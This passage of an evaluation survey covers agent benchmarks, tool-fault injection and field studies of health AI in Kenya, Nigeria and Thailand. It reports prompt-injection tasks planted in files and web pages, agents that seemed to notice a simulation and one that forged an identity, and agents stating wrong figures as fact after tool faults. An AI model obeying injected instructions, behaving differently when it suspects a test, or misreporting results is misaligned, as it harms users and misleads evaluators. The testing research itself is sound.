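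Noisy and quiet real-world recordings can differ in more than noise, as they did in the FarmerChat study. One solution is to degrade the same item in a real setting. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) does this with 1,000 images, comparing faults added by software with photographs of the same images taken from screens and prints. A speech tester could play a clean recording through a loudspeaker in a busy market and record it on a cheap phone. This would keep the words and the speaker the same, but a person talking in that market would probably also raise their voice, which the test would not capture.

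## Agents in local workspaces and with failing tools

An agent can understand a request and still fail, for example because a spreadsheet follows another country's conventions or a payment service doesn't respond. Testers can recreate these conditions by building the workspace that someone in a particular country would have, or by making the tools fail on purpose.

### Office work in eight settings

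*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and eight cultures, with separate American and British sets for English. Each task belongs to an invented person with a job and a home town. Amélie, for example, is an administrator at a home-care association in Lyon. She wants the agent to check a colleague's mileage claim, update a spreadsheet and email the treasurer the approved amount. The agent has to find the distance (112 km) and the rate (€0.38 per km), then write the result as "42,56". It fails if it writes "42.56", because French uses a decimal comma.

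The tasks were written for each setting rather than translated. For each one, people wrote 20 characters and 80 tasks, and an automated process generated 30 more characters and at least 150 more tasks directly in the local language. People born and living in the country then checked whether each task was realistic, fitted local laws and customs, and could be solved from the files. The team kept 200 tasks per setting, so at least 120 in each are machine-generated.

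The agent works in a copy of the person's folder, which holds spreadsheets, documents, messages and a calendar. Between 15 and 20 of the files are distractors, such as last year's version of the file it needs. The agent takes up to 30 actions, one at a time, and the evaluator then inspects the folder.

An agent passes a task only if all the required results are correct and every other file is unchanged, byte for byte. In one Italian task, the user wanted a building case marked as expired in this year's register. The agent first marked it in an old copy, then found the current register and marked it there too. A test that checked only the current register would have passed the agent despite the damage to the old copy.

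| Agent | Required results correct | Also changed nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.9% | 24.1% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 10.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, at 49.2%. It failed about a sixth of the tasks it had otherwise completed because it had changed another file, and for Llama 3.3-70B the share was two fifths. The rule against changing other files may be slightly too strict, since re-saving a file can alter its bytes without changing anything a user would notice. Raising the step limit from 30 to 50 only increased Gemini's score to 49.5%.

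### Dates, decimals and the language gap

Nearly all the agents did best in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 57.6% in the two English settings and 46.4% in the other six. Its lowest score was 38.6%, in Chinese. Qwen 3-32B, a Chinese model, had the highest score in Chinese, 43.5%, and its score dropped less in Chinese than Gemini's did.

To find out why, Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed runs. Writing dates or numbers in another country's format caused 6.8% of the failures in English settings and 21.4% in the other settings. No other kind of error was much more common outside English. If these shares, which are for all agents combined, also held for Gemini 3.1 Pro, format errors would lower its score by about 3 points in English and by 11 to 12 points elsewhere. That difference would account for most of the 11-point gap.

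That would be fairly good news for developers, because giving a model a rule about decimal commas is easier than improving its Italian. The benchmark also counts both minor and serious formatting errors as failures. A treasurer in Lyon would understand "42.56", but a date in American format can make a 3 April deadline in an Italian calendar look like 4 March.

The settings have different tasks, matched only in their overall mix of topics, applications and lengths, so some of the gap may come from harder tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a score of 49% could come from an agent that always completes the same half of the tasks or from one with an even chance on every task. An office could plan around the first agent much more easily. With 1,600 tasks, chance alone could move a score by about 2.4 points either way, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain. The newest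 of them came out in May 2026, and the best current agents may do better.

### The institutes' third joint test

After testing translated chat prompts, the AI safety institutes tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this second test, which had two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the second, on cyberattacks.

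In the first part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in English and in translations into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an ordinary request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group was harmless unless the agent was careless. For example, one user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

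The larger agent, a closed commercial model, behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight one did so in 14% to 35%. The larger agent scored highest in English, but the smaller one did not, and no language was consistently safer. With 156 tasks, chance can move a score by about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages may not be real.

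The scores also mix safety with competence. An agent that couldn't operate its tools failed the password-type tasks, and in English, agents failed in some way to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. An agent that used its tools badly could therefore look more dangerous than it was, whereas in the chat tests, models that didn't understand a request could look safer than they were.

The institutes ran the test mainly to learn how to test agents. Translation was harder than for chat because they had to translate about 130 simulated tools per language as well as the tasks. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but leaves the old name in the tool's contact list, the agent can't find that person. Such errors broke some of the tools. By agreement, the institutes translated the names of tools and variables only where programmers in that language would, or where doing so might reveal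 a failure.

Some tools were also unrealistic. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rejected a search format that works on the real site, and agents kept using that format. A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One of them created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

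Seah and colleagues recommend scoring the agent's steps as well as its final result. If an agent starts a fraud and then pauses to ask the user a question, the final result may look harmless. Judging whole runs is difficult for models, and the two model judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

### What the cyber tests showed about settings

In the second part, two open-weight models attempted security puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). Each model normally had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

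Most changes made little difference. Neither new instructions nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one of the two models. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although one model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. That model was apparently repeating unproductive approaches, so a higher limit only let it continue for longer.

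Over repeated attempts at the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. A test with one attempt per task, like WorldBench, would record each of these tasks as simply a pass or a failure. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, advises testers to try out settings on a few tasks for each model, set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and make sure that every task can be completed. The third recommendation came from the exercise itself, where the models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

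### How to make a tool fail

Nobody planned those bugs, so they made the results harder to interpret. With fault injection, the tester causes the failure and so knows what went wrong and when. Suppose an agent has to look up a customer's debt and send a reminder.

First, the tester chooses a fault. The lookup could time out, return an error, or return last month's balance as if it were current.

A small program intercepts the agent's calls to the tool. It can block a call and return an error, or let the call through and alter the reply. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), the program also records a clean run, then replays the same replies with one altered, so any early difference in the agent's behaviour comes from that reply.

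The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. A transient fault clears by itself, a permanent one occurs on every call, and an intermittent one comes and goes. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes a related distinction between faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, and those it can't, such as a suspended account.

Finally, the tester scores the recovery, and the right response depends on the fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. The agent should try again if a service is briefly unavailable, fill in the field if the error message points to an empty one, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. Retrying carries a risk, because a payment that timed out may have gone through and a second attempt could pay twice. A scoring program should therefore check the account as well as the agent's message.

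Many small models don't retry when they should. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool's reply, five of six open-weight models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. On one benchmark's visible errors, adding a note about the error and what to do next raised the success rate of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 14.2 points. The results of a fault test therefore depend partly on the software around the model.

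### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used fault injection as part of a wider set of measures. They tested 15 models on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault from this mix:

| Fault | Share of faults |
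|---|---|
| No reply in time | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Connection failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Unreadable reply | 3% |
| Empty reply | 2% |

Their measure of fault robustness is a ratio:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, with a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, while one that stays at 20% scores a perfect 1 despite being far less useful. The ratio of new to original accuracy measures resilience separately from ability, so reports should also give the original accuracy.

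Most of the models scored close to 1, but the test rarely exposed them to faults. After triggering a fault, the program itself retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent received a fault only if all three retries failed, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would receive a fault on roughly one task in five, so even poor handling of faults might barely lower its accuracy.

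The same team measured how consistently an agent performs by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Other measures cover changes in wording and data formats, and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The score excludes safety violations because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

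Over the two years of releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly than tool faults did. Most models still performed well when the researchers changed the format of the dates and field names that the agents read. The agents in WorldBench had to *write* dates and amounts in a local format, which seems to be a different problem.

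### When faults are permanent

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much harsher test, with a mix of faults based on programmers' reports. The team collected 57,240 GitHub discussion threads about 1,774 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A language model sorted the failures by type and duration, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or damaged replies, and 10% are delays or missing replies; 91% of all faults are permanent.

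The team ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, which pass messages between a model and its tools. A model judge scored how well each agent had completed its task. The average score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Most runs with faults still finished, but their answers were much worse.

Some of that loss was probably unavoidable. If the only source of a figure stays down, the best an agent can do is say so, which still leaves the task incomplete. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore shows how much the faults hurt the user's results, but it's a poor measure of how well the agents reacted. Given this fall and the near-perfect ratios in the previous study, calling an agent "robust to tool faults" means little unless the tester states how often the faults reach the agent and how long they last.

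The study did not find the larger model more resilient than the smaller one. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one finished 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kept almost the same share of their scores without faults, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to +0.37, wide enough to include a large advantage for either model. Their scores without faults were also similar (8.37 and 8.13), so the larger model wasn't much more capable on these tasks. Two models from one family are too few to show whether more capable models handle failing tools better.

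The framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost the least performance, but they also met far fewer faults per run than agents in the worst-affected framework (2.3 versus 8.6). Some agents avoided the faults by never calling a tool. One did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. An agent can't do this when the task needs current information, such as today's bus times.

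### Loud and silent failures

A tool fails loudly when it returns an error and silently when it returns a wrong result that looks normal. An agent can also fail loudly, by telling the user that it couldn't get the data, or silently, by presenting a wrong answer as fact.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, counted both kinds of agent failure. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, injected nine types of fault, and compared the answers with known correct ones. Every task could still be solved another way. In one run, a fault cut off half the rows of a sales table. The agent added up the remaining rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

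| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Damaged data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Incomplete data led to the most wrong answers. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, there was nothing to cut off, so the data didn't change. When permission was denied, agents seldom found the other route, but they usually admitted that they had failed. A user who is told about a failure can look elsewhere, whereas a wrong total may go straight into a report.

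Kaynar and colleagues confirmed the effect by injecting different replies at the same point in the same tasks. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply was incomplete and in 16.0% when it said the data was unavailable.

The agents also differed in how often they stated wrong answers as fact. Across all nine faults, DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1-8B in 25.9%. DeepSeek and Claude gave correct answers about equally often (67.6% and 62.9%), so a test that recorded only correct answers would have made them look much more alike than they were.

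Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When data was incomplete or damaged, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs and mostly built an answer on the first reply.

Mazumder and Lia found a similar weakness with different faults. They tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios, ten for each type of fault. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. All five did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty tool replies. In one scenario, a user asked for India's most recent population figure, and the injected reply gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five presented the old figure as current, although the reply included the year. One of these three mentioned the 2011 census in its answer,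 so a careful reader might have caught the mistake.

That scenario is a fair test because the agent could have noticed the year. An agent that receives half a table may have no sign that the rest is missing, and a person given the same rows might well add them up too. Testers who want to measure an agent's judgment should leave a clue, such as a row count that doesn't match. Without a clue, the test still shows what a user would receive, but the way to fix a wrong answer may be to make the tool report missing data.

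### Which remedies work

Retrying a tool call helps when the failure is visible. In AgentCheck, retrying raised the weakest agent's result on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but no remedy raised its result on stale data above 4 out of 10. An agent has no reason to retry a call that seems to have worked, and a second call may return the same outdated figure.

Instructions to be honest have a similar limit. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. They didn't fall when data was incomplete, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised wrong answers to 25.6%, so reasoning seems to help them notice that something is missing.

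Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% when a second model monitored the agent with the help of code that checked the agent's figures against the tool's replies. When the data was incomplete, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total would pass such a check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

### Faults from places with poor connections

None of these tests took its faults from the logs of a service used where connections are poor. Iannillo and colleagues came closest to real records, but they kept only English-language threads, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears within a minute. Of the 1,905 faults that fired in their experiment, only 9 were transient or intermittent. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about outages that come and go, which are probably common on a weak rural network.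 A weak connection may also cut replies short, and incomplete replies produced the most wrong answers in Kaynar and colleagues' test. Logs from a deployed farm advice service, showing which tool failed, how and for how long, would give testers a better mix of faults.

These tests also didn't combine deliberate faults with a workspace like Amélie's. Translation errors accidentally broke some tools in the third joint test, but the institutes couldn't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of the language. A test designed to do so could run her mileage task several times with the correct table of rates and several times with last year's table, then do the same with a matching task in English. The table in WorldBench has a column for the year, so an agent that checks it could notice the fault. The tester should score the amount and its format separately, because an agent could write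 the wrong amount but use the decimal comma correctly.

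## Testing the whole system with its network, devices and users

An agent may handle failing tools well and still be useless to a health worker whose phone keeps losing its connection. Pant and colleagues' May 2026 white paper for Wadhwani AI therefore proposes a standard for testing the whole deployed service. A voice health service, for example, includes the model, the phone's microphone, the speech recogniser, the network and the rule for passing a call to a nurse. The system under test is everything tested together, and evaluators should state exactly what it contains.

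### Three layers and a benchmark card

The paper recommends reporting three layers of results separately:

| Layer | Question | Examples for a voice service |
|---|---|---|
| **Component** | How well does each part work? | Word error rate, memory use |
| **Workflow** | Does the user complete the task? | Correct referrals, requests to repeat, calls passed to a person |
| **Operating condition** | How much worse does the service get when conditions are harder? | Loss from noise, a cheaper phone or a weak network |

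Separate results help to locate a fault. If the word error rate stays at 10% on a weak network but correct referrals fall from 90% to 70%, the fault probably isn't in the speech recogniser. Clinics may also send their data late or incomplete. Pant and colleagues point out that this can make a program that predicts health risks less accurate in use than it looked on past records.

Evaluators should also publish separate results for reference, stressed and severe conditions. A one-page benchmark card summarises the evidence for buyers and donors. The card below uses the paper's 11 fields, but the service and all its results are invented.

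| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| **System name and version** | Village Health Line 1.3, with fixed versions of its speech recogniser and language model |
| **Intended use** | Helps health workers decide whether a sick child needs a clinic that day. Not for prescribing medicine. |
| **Application profile** | Speech |
| **Deployment context** | Rural Bihar, community health workers, Android phones with 3 GB of memory, unreliable 3G |
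| **System boundary** | Phone app, speech recogniser, language model, spoken reply, transfer to a nurse |
| **Reference-condition result** | Word error rate 9%. Of 400 test calls, 91% ended in the right decision, 6% went to a nurse and 3% ended in a wrong decision. |
| **Stress-condition results** | Stressed (market noise, weak signal): 78% right, 15% to a nurse, 7% wrong. Severe (the same, with dropped calls): 52% right, 29% to a nurse, 19% wrong. |
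| **Worst subgroup or site** | Maithili speakers under stressed conditions: 63% right |
| **Failure handling** | Asks the caller to repeat once, then transfers to a nurse. A nurse rings back after a dropped call. |
| **Evidence status** | Lab only |
| **Rollout recommendation** | Pilot only |

A buyer who saw only the 91% figure would not know that, in poor conditions, the service needs enough nurses to take 15% to 29% of calls. The share of wrong decisions matters even more, because nobody steps in to correct them.

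The standard still has gaps. Pant and colleagues ask for results under severe conditions, but their card has no separate field for them, so the example puts them with the stressed results. The paper also doesn't define how bad conditions must be to count as severe, or what results would justify each rollout recommendation. It proposes the standard without testing it and calls for pilots to do so. No one yet knows whether buyers with such a card would choose better services.

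### Google's eye screening in Thailand

A well-known early case is a Google system that looked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thai nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google's model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload every image, and slow connections kept people waiting.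 One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

The model itself did well in live use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, in line with its earlier results. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution.

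The two studies are compatible because they measured different things, and a model can judge usable photographs accurately while the clinic struggles with unusable ones. In the larger study, 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. A better model would not have fixed the dim rooms or slow uploads, but one that accepted darker photographs could have reduced the number of referrals.

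### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The nurses were at least trained to use the eye-screening system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when untrained people ask a chatbot for medical advice. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios to act out, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

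The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use anything else and usually searched the web. It also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
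| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

Some of the loss happened because participants didn't give the models enough information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more later. But the larger loss came afterwards, when the model had mentioned a relevant condition and the participant didn't include it in the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so people without medical training had to pick the right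 one from suggestions that were mostly wrong.

Small differences in wording could also lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did. Language models playing the patients didn't work as a substitute for people either. Their results were better and varied less than the human results, and matched them only weakly. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated callers in the voice tests described earlier.

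The participants weren't ill, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Doctors get much of the information they need by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients. A benchmark that supplies a complete history therefore leaves much of the doctor's work untested.

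More recent tests still find problems. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that another team found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. In *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy but tended to back down when the user played down the symptom. The users were simulated, so the test shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would happen with patients. Satisfaction ratings probably wouldn't reveal it, because someone who hopes a symptom is harmless will welcome reassurance.

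### Better notes in clinics, with little change for patients

A health worker can give a model a fuller account than most patients can, and local benchmarks suggest that this should work well. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Expert physicians, who didn't know who had written each answer, rated the models higher on nine of 11 measures. On agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5, while the doctors averaged 2.86. The doctors wrote their answers by hand, and more than half of them had less than a year's experience.

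Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested such a model in practice. Its AI Consult tool, built on an OpenAI model, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study Penda conducted with OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors.

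A randomised trial in the same network later measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an emergency referral.

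Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction changed because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other, including one with 24 patients in the control group and 329 in the AI group. The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have prevented some failures or had no effect. The team planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

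The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. It also found a saving that written test cases could not have measured: spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost $0.04, not counting other costs such as building and maintaining the system.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) investigated why better notes might not mean better care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. Academic doctors later rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes alone.

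The health workers liked the tool and said it helped them give better care in 95% of cases. They changed prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. There was no clear gain in laboratory testing either. With the tool, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

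The table compares results from written records with results from people who saw or contacted the patients.

| Study | Based on written records | Based on patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Nairobi, 39,849 visits** | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could be chance |
| **Kenyan trial, 9,691 patients** | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis in the notes 1.74 times as high with AI | No clear difference in treatment failure |
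| **Kano, the 59 patients whose plans both groups rated** | Share of plans with errors 16 points lower with AI | 4 points lower, which could be chance |

A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker missed or didn't write down, so a tidier plan may look like a better one. The Kano results don't prove this, because with 59 patients the ranges around the two estimates overlap. Much of the disagreement was also about high blood pressure, and the researchers suggest that the academic doctors may have better understood its long-term danger. Still, a test of a clinical tool should include some judgments from people who have examined the patients.

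Models also did well on a benchmark from Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 spoken questions from community health workers, and all five models beat local clinicians on a sample of them. However, the health workers were told to record in a quiet place and include all the details. Nurses rejected 1,534 other questions for faults such as inaudible sound or missing information, and linguists corrected the transcripts. A service in the field would have to handle questions like those the nurses rejected.

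A newer Rwandan study should provide evidence on this. According to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, phones record actual visits, software transcribes them, and a model gives advice on diagnosis and referral, which an expert panel assesses.

### When advice arrives too late or goes unheeded

Penda's experience shows that the timing of advice matters a lot. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically. Penda first considered having it check a case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change their minds. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.

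Early versions of the tool gave red alerts whenever details were missing from a patient's history. Clinicians would soon have learned to ignore so many warnings, so Penda raised the threshold for an alert. It also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower reasoning models might have given better advice, but only after the clinician had made a decision. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had a larger effect after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

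Even so, clinicians often didn't follow good advice. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28.4%. A more accurate model would do little for patients whose clinicians don't act on its correct advice.

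Clinicians also can't be relied on to filter out bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful suggestions in 115. Of those suggestions, 67 ended up in the final notes. Penda's own staff had found no unsafe advice in an earlier check of 100 cases. At the 7.8% rate the outside reviewers found, a clean sample of 100 would have been extremely unlikely, so the two groups probably used different standards. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that agreed with the physician.

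### Hot phones and weak connections

A service that runs its model on the phone avoids the network, but its performance depends on the phone. *Nexus* (2026) found that a phone and a server gave nearly the same answers, but the phone slowed down as it warmed up. With the same settings and prompts, it generated 26.0 tokens per second at the start of one test and 15.4 later. A 300-token answer would take about 12 seconds at the first speed and 20 at the second.

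Memory limits the choice of model. The phone in that test had 8 GB of memory, but the practical limit for a model was less than 2.5 GB. *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* (2026) found that an iPhone 11 Pro couldn't run a model with 1 billion parameters at all. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that a hot phone could switch to a smaller model. Testers would then have to test the smaller model too, because it would answer users' questions when the phone was hot.

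Network delays can slow services that run the model on a distant server. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) measured delays to popular chatbots ranging from about 48 milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location. A delay of 300 milliseconds hardly matters for one written answer, but an agent that makes ten such calls in a row loses three seconds. Testers can recreate these conditions in software. *NetMCP* (Li, Du and Huang, 2025) simulates five network states and lets the agent choose tools partly by connection quality.

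A dropped connection is worse than a slow one, and a good fallback can make up for a weaker model. Suppose 80% of calls to a service stay connected, the speech recogniser understands 90% of those, and users follow 70% of the correct advice. If these failures are unrelated, the share of calls that lead to the right action is:

- **Stronger model, 95% correct:** 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 48%
- **Weaker model, 85% correct:** 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 43%
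- **Weaker model that rings back and saves half of the dropped calls:** 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 48%

Some education services are designed for weak connections. EdTech Hub's *How might low- and middle-income countries ensure embedded AI tech allows for* describes Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana that works over WhatsApp on basic phones and has improved students' results. In Sierra Leone, teachers preferred a WhatsApp chatbot to web search, partly because it used far less data, though some had trouble using it well.

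### Are system tests worth the cost?

The main objection to testing whole systems is that the results are out of date by the time they appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients in spring and summer 2025, and its results came out in June 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study published in November 2026, evaluated ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

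Cost is a problem too. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on rare outcomes such as death would probably take more than 100,000 patients. Checking everyday use is also expensive. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's approximately 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, expert review would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their own reviewers.

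These figures are a good reason not to run a large trial for every new model, but most system tests are much smaller. A team can play recorded questions through the cheapest phone its users own, slow the connection and check how the system performs. Penda tried the tool with clinicians before the main study and found that its alerts were badly timed and excessive.

Some results also remain valid after the model is replaced, because dim rooms, slow uploads and ignored alerts are still there when a developer installs a new version. Findings about conversations with the public probably go out of date sooner, because newer models may ask better questions. Teams should therefore repeat experiments like the one by Bean and colleagues more often. These cost far less than a clinical trial because the participants are healthy and take part online.

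Reporting the layers separately also saves work. If only the model changes, the team can rerun the component and workflow tests and keep its network measurements. It needs new device and timing tests only if the new model is larger or slower. A claim that a tool improves patients' health still needs a trial, since neither the high benchmark scores nor the better notes in Kenya led to clearly better patient outcomes.

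## Making tests realistic while keeping them safe

Testers can't run a field trial to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and few teams can afford field trials for every new model. Most tests therefore have to imitate real use, including its tools, time limits, computing budget and surroundings.

Tools change what a model can do. In CulturALL, for example, Gemini did better with web search. Late advice can be useless, as Penda's clinicians found, and too small a computing budget stops an agent before it finishes. A model may also behave differently if the files, accounts and people it comes across look fake.

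### How much computing to allow

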